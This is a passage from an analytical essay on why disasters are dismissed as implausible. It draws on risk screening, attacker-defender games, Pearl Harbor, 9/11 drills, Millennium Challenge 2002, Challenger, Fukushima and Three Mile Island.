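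Driscoll's other explanation concerns the level at which engineers describe a system. A diode lets current flow in one direction, while a capacitor stores charge. Engineers who list the ways each component on a circuit diagram can fail are unlikely to ask what happens if a diode turns into a capacitor. But a diode is a piece of solid material, and cracking is among the most likely ways for solid material to fail. A crack right across a diode can turn it into a capacitor by leaving two conducting parts with a gap between them.

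On 13 May 2008, while a Space Shuttle was taking on fuel, a unit that sent data to its four control computers had a cracked diode. The unit's signals built up gradually, so whether a receiver registered the first part of a message depended on the receiver's sensitivity. One computer disagreed with the other three, and three seconds later those three no longer agreed among themselves. During troubleshooting, all four disagreed, although none of them was faulty. Having four computers gave little protection because they all depended on the same source of data.

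"One component turned into another and set four healthy computers against each other" sounds contrived until it is described as "a part cracked and sent a weak signal." Before rejecting a strange fault, it is therefore worth describing it in more physical terms to see whether it looks ordinary.

Driscoll recommends being very sceptical when someone says a fault cannot happen. But the examples are all faults that did happen, so they do not show how often supposedly impossible faults occur. General scepticism also does not help a designer choose which strange faults to study. The more practical advice is to include sceptics, physicists and people from neighbouring fields in teams that review possible failures.

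### When dropping a scenario is justified

Analysts must drop most scenarios, because a plant's components can fail in too many combinations to design a barrier against each. Even in the idealised safety budget, the best plan spent nothing on known paths that were already rare enough. After Buncefield, the Board still thought a similar explosion unlikely at any such site and called for a "measured approach" to planning. It asked HSE for views on basing its advice more explicitly on the likelihood of major accidents, taking existing safety measures into account.

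A type of accident can have many precedents and still be unlikely at any one site. Paltrinieri and colleagues report that petrol and similar fuels have exploded at oil depots about once every five years since the mid-1960s. If the world had 10,000 such depots, each would have an explosion about once every 50,000 years on average. A planner could reasonably decide that other dangers were more urgent, but would be wrong to call the scenario impossible.

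Screening scenarios by estimated frequency is better than screening them by a feeling that they are not credible, because other people can check an estimate. But a cut-off for individual scenarios is not enough, since many rare scenarios can add up to a substantial risk. Suppose a site's owners will accept one disaster in 100,000 years, and analysts drop every scenario they expect less often than once in a million years. If they drop 200 scenarios that each happen once in two million years, together these cause a disaster every 10,000 years on average, ten times as often as the owners will accept.

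Analysts can also easily get almost any scenario below a fixed cut-off by splitting the scenario into versions for each tank, wind direction and hour of the day. A sounder rule is to drop the least likely scenarios first, and stop before their combined frequency exceeds a small share of the frequency the owners will accept. Splitting a scenario does not change that total. If some of the dropped scenarios would do much more harm than others, they should count for more in the total.

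Frequency estimates must also account for conditions that make an accident more likely. *Review of Vapor Cloud Explosion Incidents* (Atkinson, Hall and McGillivray, 2016) covers 24 major incidents. Near-windless weather occurs only about 5 per cent of the time, but 12 of the incidents clearly happened in it and five more probably did. Counting only the 12 clear cases, incidents were about 19 times as frequent per hour in calm weather as at other times. In the review's modelling, a cloud typically covered several hundred times as much ground in calm air as in a light wind, making it far more likely to reach something that could ignite it. An analyst who overlooks this might divide the frequency of a dangerous leak by 20 because calm weather is rare, and then drop the scenario.

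A few estimates that are far too low can make the combined risk of the dropped scenarios much higher than analysts calculated. Suppose they drop 200 scenarios, each expected once in 100 million years, so that any one of them is expected about once in 500,000 years. If two of the scenarios actually happen once in 10,000 years each, one of the 200 will happen about once in 5,000 years, a hundred times as often as expected. To justify the cut-off, analysts would have to show that such errors are very rare, for example by checking how similar estimates have turned out. They would also need to allow for scenarios that nobody listed, which people tend to underestimate, as in the experiment with the pruned fault tree.

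Some barriers reduce the need for accurate estimates because they work whatever caused the accident. After Buncefield, the Board asked the industry to consider vapour detectors near tanks and valves that close automatically when something is wrong. At Buncefield, such a system would have had 24 minutes to act between the first spill and the explosion.

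## When an attacker chooses the path, and what red teams do about it

At the imaginary chemical plant, a barrier on the obvious path did not make the obscure ones more dangerous. But an attacker who finds the obvious path guarded can try another. The probability of an attack along a given path therefore depends partly on what the defenders believe, because their beliefs determine what they guard.

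### A game with two targets

Suppose a jeweller keeps £10 million of stock in a vault and £4 million in an old warehouse. One team of guards can protect one site each night, and a thief succeeds only at the other. Without guards, the thief would always rob the vault. The jeweller might conclude that nobody would rob the warehouse, and put the guards at the vault every night. A thief who notices this will rob the warehouse and take £4 million. The warehouse was an unlikely target until the jeweller relied on that and guarded only the vault.

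The jeweller can do better by choosing the site at random each night. If the guards are at the vault with probability *q*, the thief can expect 10(1 − *q*) million pounds from the vault and 4*q* million from the warehouse. Both equal about £2.86 million when *q* is 5/7. So guarding the "implausible" warehouse two nights in seven, at random, cuts the expected loss from £4 million to £2.86 million. If the thief can see where the guards are on the night, choosing at random no longer helps, and the jeweller's best choice is to guard the vault and accept the loss of £4 million.

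Some targets can safely go unguarded. Suppose the jeweller's vault holds £10 million and guards stop only 80 per cent of robberies at the site they protect. The vault is then worth £2 million on average to the thief even when it is guarded every night, so the jeweller doesn't need to guard a shed that holds £1 million. Comparing the shed with the thief's other options is a much better way to judge the risk than checking whether anyone has robbed it before.

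This reasoning assumes that the jeweller knows what the thief wants and can do. A thief who wants documents kept in the warehouse would value the two sites differently, and one who cannot open the warehouse door would not go there.

### Schelling and Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor

Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941 is a classic case of defenders expecting an attack somewhere else. On 27 November the Navy Department had sent its commanders a war warning, reproduced in *Pearl Harbor Warnings* from OLLI at George Mason University. The department expected Japan to move within days against the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula, or possibly Borneo, and did not list Hawaii among the likely targets.

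The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied this failure in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), and the economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword. The business blog SKMurphy (2018) reprints long extracts from both. Schelling thought that few governments had ever been so alert to an attack, but that the US government had spent its effort on the "obvious" Japanese moves. He wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility they haven't considered seriously looks strange, so they assume it is improbable and see no need to consider it seriously. This reasoning is circular, because their own neglect made the possibility look strange.

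Schelling also argued that the raid was a long shot for Japan only in that war with the United States was one, and that it was not especially reckless once Japan had decided on war. Suppose an analyst early in 1941 had put the chance of war that year at 10 per cent, and the chance that a war would open with a raid on Hawaii at 20 per cent. The analyst would then have given the raid a 2 per cent chance. By 27 November the Navy thought war was imminent, so the estimate should have risen towards 20 per cent, but an analyst who remembered only that the raid was far-fetched would have left it at 2 per cent.

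Even Japan's decision to go to war looks less strange when compared with its alternatives. According to the defence scholar Jeffrey Record, these were economic suffocation or giving up its empire on the Asian mainland.

The raid also depended on where the Americans had put their ships. Schelling noted that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target", and that Japan would have called off the raid if the fleet had not been at Pearl Harbor.

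Wohlstetter divided the evidence available before the attack into signals, which are clues that point to an enemy's action or intention, and noise, the mass of irrelevant or contradictory clues around them. Signals are hard to pick out when analysts are listening for the wrong ones, and more information can make this harder. After an attack, people soon forget the noise, so the signals seem to have been obvious. Even analysts who read a signal correctly may not know what the enemy will do, because an enemy can nearly always change its plans. Wohlstetter concluded that no source of intelligence would provide certainty and that plans had to work without it.

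False warnings can far outnumber genuine ones. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House before the attacks of 11 September 2001, estimated that there had been tens of thousands of warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorists, and probably hundreds of thousands. If one warning in 50,000 were genuine and analysts dismissed 99 per cent of the false ones, about 500 false warnings would still remain for each genuine one.

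Noise was only one of the problems in 1941. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, an article for intelligence officers, blames a false stereotype of the Japanese as people who could not build good weapons or fly aircraft well. Foreign observers of the war in China had seen plenty of evidence against it. In the terms of the game, the Americans had misjudged what the attacker could do. Northridge also recalls a professor with no secret information who told an audience on 5 December that Japan would probably attack that weekend, with a diversionary raid on Hawaii. But one correct forecast, remembered afterwards, does not show that officials could have recognised it as correct at the time.

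### The hijacking drill that planners rejected

In April 2001, officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defense command, suggested an exercise simulating the crash of a hijacked airliner into the Pentagon. Planners for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea. Five months later, al-Qaeda hijackers flew one airliner into the Pentagon and two into the World Trade Center, and a fourth crashed in Pennsylvania.

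The rejection became public in 2004, when a watchdog group released an email that it attributed to a former NORAD officer. According to the email, which the group's director, Danielle Brian, quoted in *POGO letter to Hon. Thomas K. Kean*, the planners had considered such an attack "too unrealistic". Brian presented this as a refusal to prepare for a very likely attack.

Military officials described a narrower decision. According to CBS News' *Military Mulled Terror Plane Drill*, the exercise was meant to let military leaders practise responding to a crisis after an accident or attack had disabled the Pentagon's operations centres. The hijacking was one of several scenarios the planners rejected. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) confirmed that the planners had thought it too unrealistic, but added that they had also worried it would distract from the exercise's main subject,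 a war in Korea. The airliner in the scenario was coming from overseas, unlike those hijacked in the real attacks, which took off from American airports.

NORAD did run other exercises about hijacked aircraft used as weapons. One had the World Trade Center as a target, according to a USA Today story reprinted by the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky (2004). In another, fighters pretended to shoot down a jet over the Atlantic that was supposedly carrying chemical poisons. The aircraft in these drills came from abroad too. An exception was a double hijacking from airports in the western United States, which NORAD planned before the attacks and ran afterwards. The Associated Press' *Hijacking drill tests U.S. response* reported that more than 1,500 people took part.

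It is unclear how much NORAD could have learned from such drills. NORAD said it had used real aircraft to play the hijacked ones. But in Oredigger61's *9-11*, a blogger who describes working for the Commission writes that the hijackings in these exercises were generally played out only on paper and did not prepare NORAD for the attacks. According to the Commission's own account, excerpted in History on the Net's *The 9/11 Commission*, NORAD had not recognised the threat of terrorists hijacking airliners inside the United States and using them as missiles.

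The official hijacking procedures were designed for a different kind of event. A pilot would report the hijacking by radio or with a special code, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would ask the Pentagon for a fighter to follow five miles behind the aircraft. *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, by the 9/11 Commission's staff, identified three assumptions behind these procedures, all of which proved false.

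| Assumption | What happened on 11 September |
|---|---|
| The aircraft would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear | The hijackers turned off the transponders, which identify an aircraft to controllers, on three of the four aircraft |
| There would be time to pass requests up the FAA and NORAD chains of command | The military had nine minutes' notice before the first crash, the most it had for any of the four |
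| The hijackers would behave in the traditional way | The hijackers meant to crash all four aircraft |

The rejected drill shows that at least some officers had imagined an airliner hitting the Pentagon, and that planners called the scenario unrealistic shortly before it happened. Running the drill might not have prevented the attack, because it was meant to practise working without the Pentagon and involved a flight from overseas that the military expected to have time to intercept. These accounts also leave out the other rejected scenarios. If the planners turned down a dozen and only this one came true, their judgment was better than the single case suggests.

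An earlier exercise, in 1998, gives further reason for doubt. Clarke asked officials what they would do if terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives in Atlanta and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to authorise the rules for using force, and that there was no mechanism for getting that authorisation. The exercise found a real weakness but ended without a clear solution.

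In August 1999, the FAA's analysts listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among a few main scenarios for an attack by Osama bin Laden's followers. They judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. The analysts had noticed the unguarded target but misjudged its value to the attackers, who did not want to bargain.

### How red teams handle plausibility

A red team is a group asked to attack a system or plan to find its weaknesses. It can start with the harm and ask what an attacker would need to cause it, whereas a hazard analyst may drop a scenario as not credible before studying it.

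The 9/11 Commission described how this could have worked. American intelligence agencies had spent decades developing methods to prevent surprise attacks. The agencies would think about how an enemy might attack, identify signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those signs, and prepare defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not apply these methods to aircraft used as weapons. The Commission thought that if the Center had worked back from an airliner hitting a building, it would soon have noticed that terrorists needed someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die, which they had never had before. Suspicious people training to fly airliners would then have been an obvious sign to look for.

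Two such signs appeared in the summer of 2001. In July the FBI reported possible terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona. In August officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. Top CIA officials received a briefing on the arrest headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The news had no effect on warnings because nobody had set up the system to look for it. The Commission knew which plot to work back from, so it probably made the task look easier than it would have been. Still, an analyst could have worked out from the idea of the attack that it required a trained pilot, without knowing the date or the target.

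Red teams also take some premises as given, as testers of AI models often do. An exercise can begin with the Pentagon's operations centres out of action, because officers need to practise the same things whether a fire, a bomb or an airliner has disabled them. The planners who rejected the airliner in 2001 could have kept most of the exercise's value by choosing another cause, but they would have lost any chance to learn about hijackings. Such an exercise indicates only what would happen if the premise were true, so anyone who wants to know the overall risk must still estimate how likely the premise is.

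Another technique is to combine weaknesses that seem minor on their own. In the 1990s a presidential commission pointed out lax screening of airline passengers and their belongings. Cockpit doors were weak, crews had trained for a different kind of hijacking, and anyone at the controls could switch off the transponder. Each weakness seemed tolerable to people who expected hijackers to land and negotiate. Together they let a small group take control of an airliner that was hard to track.

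Such a chain looks contrived because so many things have to go right, but an attacker can arrange some of them and wait for the rest. Suppose an attack needs ten independent conditions, each of which holds on one day in ten. By chance, all ten would hold on one day in ten billion. If the attacker can bring about eight of them and check the other two before acting, the attack is possible on about one day in 100. An analyst judging how plausible an attack is should therefore count only the conditions that the attacker can neither control nor wait for.

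A successful red team proves at most that a path exists. The team may have more time, skill or inside knowledge than any real attacker, and it is trying to succeed, so the number of paths it finds does not estimate how often attacks will happen.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

One of the best-known disputes over an "unrealistic" attack arose from a war game that the US Joint Forces Command ran in July and August 2002. Millennium Challenge 2002 cost $250 million, took three weeks, and combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the game's purpose as assessing a new concept of war called Rapid Decisive Operations. In the Persian Gulf, a "Blue" American force, as imagined for the year 2007, faced a "Red" force led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper.

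*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. Blue sent Red an ultimatum that amounted to a demand for surrender, and Van Riper decided to strike first. Red fired missiles from land, from commercial ships, and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The attack, which Van Riper said took five or perhaps ten minutes, overwhelmed Blue's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

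In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper wrote that Red had designed its methods around Blue's strengths. Because Blue could intercept electronic messages, Red sent its most sensitive orders by courier and used flashing lights to direct aircraft on the ground. The report stayed secret until 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

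After the attack, the officers controlling the game counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, they based this count on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". Later they ordered Red to leave weapons where Blue could destroy them, and refused to let Red use chemical weapons. Van Riper objected that from 29 July Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think, adapt and win. He stepped down as commander and became an adviser.

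In the U.S. Department of Defense press briefing transcript *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), General Buck Kernan, the command's head, defended the exercise and denied that anyone had decided the results in advance. He explained that the real ships had to stay in designated training lanes, and the computer placed the simulated fleet in the same positions, close to shore, although the Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. His staff had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. He said the transport aircraft for the live landings were available for only 36 hours, so the game could not stop whenever Red gained the advantage.

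These are good reasons to doubt that a real attack would have sunk 19 ships. Van Riper's report addresses a related fault in the model, which prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When a retired naval officer removed every hit by those missiles, the losses fell by only one ship. But that correction did not account for the fleet's position or the missing defences. Other features of the game helped Blue, which had weapons such as an airborne laser that the Pentagon did not expect to have until well after 2007.

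Another finding is that the new intelligence method the exercise was supposed to test gave Blue's staff no warning of Red's attack. This depends much less on the model, because the method would have failed to warn them even if the attack had sunk only two ships. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment and could see both sides' moves, knew that Red was about to strike. He told reporters that Blue's commander had sensed it but that the staff "had absolutely no idea", and he said that the method had obviously failed.

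Refloating the fleet was reasonable, since thousands of troops were waiting to take part, and it did not require anyone to discard what the attack had revealed. The way officials dismissed Red's choices is harder to defend. Kernan told Van Riper that he was "playing out of character", and, according to Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, an adjudicator ruled that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. If defenders can rule out any move they did not expect, a red team can find only the weaknesses the defenders already know about. Zenko reports that the command eventually acknowledged in its final report that scripting had ensured Blue's victory. That victory was no evidence that Blue's concepts would work against a real enemy. Blue's commander took the defeat seriously and, by his own estimate, went on to set up at least 20 red teams.

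### Movie-plot threats

Taking strange attacks seriously can also waste a lot of money. In 2005 the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised planning against "movie-plot threats", specific and vivid attacks of the kind a screenwriter might invent. Defending against one plot helps only if the defenders have guessed correctly, and terrorists who find it blocked can choose another. Vivid details also make a plot seem more likely than it is, as they did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Schneier recommended spending on intelligence and investigation, which can stop attackers whatever they are planning, and on emergency response, which reduces the harm from any attack.

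The jeweller's problem supports this advice when there are many possible targets. With 100 warehouses, each holding £4 million, the best random schedule for one team of guards only lowers the expected loss from £4 million to £3.98 million. If the jeweller instead keeps the guards at the vault and buys a tracking system that recovers half of anything stolen, the expected loss falls to £2 million, whichever warehouse the thief chooses.

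Pearl Harbor partly supports Schneier's advice. A defence designed for the attack that officials expected in the Philippines did not protect Hawaii, and Wohlstetter's conclusion that plans must work without certainty also favours general readiness. But the government already had plenty of intelligence and misread much of it because it was considering too few possibilities. Like Schneier, Schelling disliked planning around a few vivid dangers, but he wanted planners to allow for a wider range of them.

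The September 2001 attacks provide evidence on both sides. In January 2000 American intelligence officers were following two future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, in Malaysia. The officers lost them in Bangkok, and the two men flew to Los Angeles unnoticed. Better investigation might have uncovered the plot even if nobody had imagined airliners as weapons, although the 9/11 Commission doubted that putting the men on a watchlist would have been enough by itself. But the reports about flight schools meant little to people who had not thought about that kind of attack. Investigators cannot follow every odd fact, and a scenario can help them decide which ones matter.

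Schneier's objection is strongest when a defence works against only one plot. The Commission thought a study of suicide hijacking could have suggested many broader measures, such as stronger cockpit doors and searches of passengers whom the screening system had flagged. These would also have made it harder to hijack an aircraft for ransom, the threat officials already considered realistic.

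## How many disasters were foreseen and ignored

Many disasters follow a path that someone had clearly pointed out. Engineers described the failure that destroyed the Space Shuttle Challenger more than eight years before it happened. The company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had calculated that a tsunami could reach almost exactly the height of the one that flooded the plant. Such cases are the strongest evidence against the claim that disasters look far-fetched because people have guarded the obvious paths. If that claim were right, few disasters would follow a path that had been clearly pointed out.

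### The Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings sealed the joint, the second as a backup for the first.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced warnings about the booster joint to 1977. In a pressure test that year, the joint opened slightly, although the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Three months later he drafted a memo warning of "catastrophic failure", and a year after that he drafted another, to which the Commission found no reply.

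In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the second O-ring might not work once the joint had opened, which meant a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, but officials waived that requirement in March 1983.

In January 1985 a Shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet. Engineers who inspected the recovered boosters found that hot gas had passed the first O-ring in a joint of the type that later failed. On a flight that April, the first O-ring in a different joint never sealed, and gas eroded the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which was supposed to stay in force until NASA solved the problem or showed that it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. On 31 July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned a vice president that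 if one of the main joints failed in the same way, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at Challenger's launch time the next day. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Witnesses told the Presidential Commission that George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Thiokol's staff then conferred privately for half an hour. A senior manager asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to put on his "management hat", and the company reversed its advice. Lund later testified that they had been trying to prove the motor would not work, when they normally had to prove it would.

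The top officials who approved the launch did not know about the original recommendation or the six waivers. The Presidential Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

The people on the call also made the mistake of comparing only the flights with heat damage to the seals, which had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no clear pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300.

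A leak test could also explain the damage, because it blew holes in the putty that protected the seals, and all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test's pressure. But of the fifteen flights after that change, six had damage in the main joints, including all four cold ones. If cold had made no difference, the chance of the six including all four would be about one in 90.

People could imagine the Challenger accident without an elaborate story. The designers had added a second O-ring because they knew the first might leak, and NASA kept flying after learning that the second might not stop a leak.

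### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, and a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactors melted down. The main buildings of the four worst-hit units stood about 10 metres above sea level.

The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) lists the estimates that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had made or used.

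| Date | Basis | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| From 1966 | The tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | A method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | A magnitude 8.2 earthquake along the Japan Trench | 8.4–10.2 m, flooding land up to 15.7 m |
| 2008 | A model of a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data | 6.1 m |
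| March 2011 | The actual tsunami | Flooded land up to 15.5 m |

The magnitude 8.2 scenario came from a government research body, which had concluded in 2002 that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. It put the chance at 20 per cent within 30 years, according to 失敗学会, a Japanese association that studies failures. Even if only one in ten such earthquakes flooded the plant, it would flood about once in 1,300 years. That risk sounds remote to most people but was far too high for a nuclear plant, because a common target for existing reactors is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years.

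TEPCO staff later gave three reasons for not acting on the 2008 figures. They had no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, neither the engineers' society nor government agencies expected a large tsunami to start there, and nobody had settled the source of the 869 tsunami. The company asked for more research. Yet it did guard against dangers it found credible. It raised its pumps after the tsunami estimates of 2002 and 2009, and built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre after an earthquake in 2007.

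The Japanese parliament's inquiry was harsher. *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012) concludes that the direct causes were "all foreseeable". Since 2006, both TEPCO and the regulator had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The regulator had also told operators that they need not consider a complete loss of power, because it was improbable, and only afterwards asked them to write the justification for that judgment. The regulator's head of earthquake safety said he first saw TEPCO's higher tsunami estimates on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

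TEPCO's calculation predicted the flood correctly but assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.2. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9.0, which releases about sixteen times as much energy. The official hazard map divided the region into zones and did not consider an earthquake that ruptured several at once, although some seismologists had warned that magnitude 9 was possible. The plant could have been protected without predicting that earthquake. The Onagawa nuclear plant was about half as far from the epicentre and faced a 13-metre tsunami, but its site was 14.8 metres above sea level, and all three of its reactors shut down safely.

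Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives should have foreseen the flood. A criminal court acquitted three of them in 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. In 2022 a civil court ordered four former executives to pay 13 trillion yen, finding that they could have prevented the disaster, according to The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*. In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the remaining acquittals final, and Newsday reported that the court considered a tsunami of that size unforeseeable. A high court overturned the civil award three months later, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The acquittals do not show that TEPCO was right to wait, because convicting someone of negligence requires much stronger evidence than deciding to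 move a generator uphill.

### Three Mile Island and ordinary causes

Hopkins (2001) argues in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, explain the accident. He rejects Perrow's view of it as the model of an accident that nobody could have understood in time. Hopkins had found similar management failures behind other disasters, including a 1994 explosion at the Moura coal mine in Australia.

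The best evidence for this view comes from Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and a misleading water-level reading led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and its core was unharmed. In February 1978 a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, and asked the company to send operators new instructions. The company had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

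A National Academies account also gives ordinary causes: machinery that was hard to handle, poorly trained operators, and regulation that lulled managers into neglecting their responsibilities.

Perrow had anticipated this kind of explanation. His *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) opens with the common belief that better training, equipment or design can prevent accidents, and treats the improvements made after Three Mile Island as useful but minor. He could also reply that poor training and unanswered memos are common in plants that never have a serious accident, so they cannot explain why this plant had one. Better management may not be enough either. According to a book review of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow thought that complex systems need operators who can act independently, while tightly coupled ones need central control, and that no organisation can easily provide both.

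Hopkins has the better case on Three Mile Island itself. The same valve failure and operator mistake had occurred together eighteen months earlier, and an engineer had understood what they meant. Perrow's point that other plants had the same faults but no accident is harder to answer, and it applies to every disaster that was preceded by a written warning.

### Predictable surprises

In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins define a predictable surprise as a disaster that catches people unprepared even though they had all the information they needed to anticipate it. Leaders know that the problem exists and is getting worse, but fixing it would cost money now, while the benefit is uncertain and comes later. A small group may also profit from delay and lobby for it. One of the book's main cases is airline security before September 2001.

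Suppose a repair costs £10 million and removes a 1 per cent yearly chance of a £5 billion accident. The repair saves £50 million a year on average, so the owners should pay for it. But a manager who expects to stay for three years has a 97 per cent chance of leaving before any accident, so they can postpone the repair and will probably look prudent.

People who guard the obvious paths overlook obscure ones because those paths really are unlikely, but in a predictable surprise, people may call a path unlikely because guarding it would be expensive. NAIIC thought TEPCO had done this, using a biased calculation of the probability of a tsunami to justify doing nothing.

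### What hindsight does to warnings

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable, an effect now called hindsight bias. In one experiment, participants read an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff did not tell one group the result, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had happened.

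Participants who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. The first group gave a Gurkha victory 21 per cent, and people who believed it had happened gave it 38 per cent. Participants who had read an outcome also rated the facts that fitted it as more relevant. In later experiments Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and the bias remained.

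Ray, Boisjoly and TEPCO's analysts wrote down their findings before the disasters, so hindsight bias can't explain why those documents exist. But hindsight makes them look clearer and more important than they did among all the others at the time. A related difficulty is that a cause can be insignificant in one situation and crucial in another (Jörgensen, Duijm and Troen, 2011).

Challenger's engineers could read earlier damage to the booster seals as a warning or as evidence that the seals tolerated damage. The Commission's flight table shows signs of heat, erosion or escaping gas at the seals on 14 of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered, and all 14 landed safely. On the night before the launch, someone pointed out that gas had passed a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger from cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded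 in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the signals had seemed mixed, weak or routine to the people who received them.

### How many warnings come to nothing

*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) screened about 19,400 reports of unusual events at American reactors from 1969 to 1979. It examined 529 in depth and classed 169 as precursors, meaning events that could have led to severe core damage. Only one of them, Three Mile Island, did. An investigator who starts from that accident and works backwards will find the similar 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, but may never look at the other precursors.

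A warning may have been correct and useful even if no accident followed. Some precursors led to repairs that may have prevented an accident, and others did no harm only by luck. Ignoring a warning can also be a mistake even when most warnings are not followed by an accident. According to the National Academies account, cleaning up Three Mile Island eventually cost more than a billion dollars, or about $6 million for each of the 169 precursors. If effective repairs had cost less than that on average, making all of them would have been cheaper than the clean-up.

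These figures cover formal reports of things that had already gone wrong. Memos that predict trouble are harder to count, because investigators collect those about the part that failed but not similar memos about parts that worked. Without the uncollected memos, nobody can calculate how often a warning like Boisjoly's turns out to be right.

### How investigators choose causes

Every cause of an accident has causes of its own, so investigators need a rule for when to stop asking why. Jens Rasmussen observed that they tend to stop at a familiar kind of fault that they know how to remedy.

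In one chapter, the Presidential Commission attributed the loss of Challenger to the failed joint and found that no other part of the Shuttle had contributed. In other chapters, it blamed the decision to launch and a history of errors that began with the joint's design. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, investigators traced both accidents further back, to NASA's organisation and to political and budget decisions.

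Investigators of the Fukushima accident also traced it to different causes. TEPCO, the plant's operator, blamed the tsunami. NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's commission, thought the earthquake might also have damaged one of the reactors, and accused TEPCO of blaming the tsunami, which was less expected, to avoid responsibility. The commission traced the root causes to the relationship between TEPCO and its regulators, while its chairman blamed Japanese culture.

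Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) studied eight manuals for accident investigators and named this problem "what-you-look-for-is-what-you-find". Each manual rests on a model of how accidents happen, and investigators who follow the manual tend to find the kinds of cause its model includes. *Improvements in rules and regulations to support sensemaking in safety-critical maritime operations* (Johnsen, Kilskar and Danielsen, 2019) gives examples from several industries. One source attributes more than 75 per cent of marine accidents to human error, while a review of aviation and nuclear accidents found that about half had their root causes in design. Ships and reactors may fail in different ways, but Johnsen and colleagues consider human error a symptom of deeper problems, so they would probably classify many of the marine accidents differently.

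As with the Dutch and American shipping accidents, the number of causes in a report therefore cannot measure how contrived an accident was.

### Known paths and guarded paths

We can test the claim about guarding against the alternatives by asking whether anyone knew of the path beforehand and whether a barrier protected it. The table gives the answers for the main disasters discussed so far.

| Disaster | Who knew of the path? | What guarded it? |
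|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | American officers, who described a dawn air raid on Hawaii in March 1941 | Defences that were not ready, because commanders expected an attack elsewhere |
| Tenerife, 1977 | Everyone in aviation | Take-off clearances, radio procedures and other crew members |
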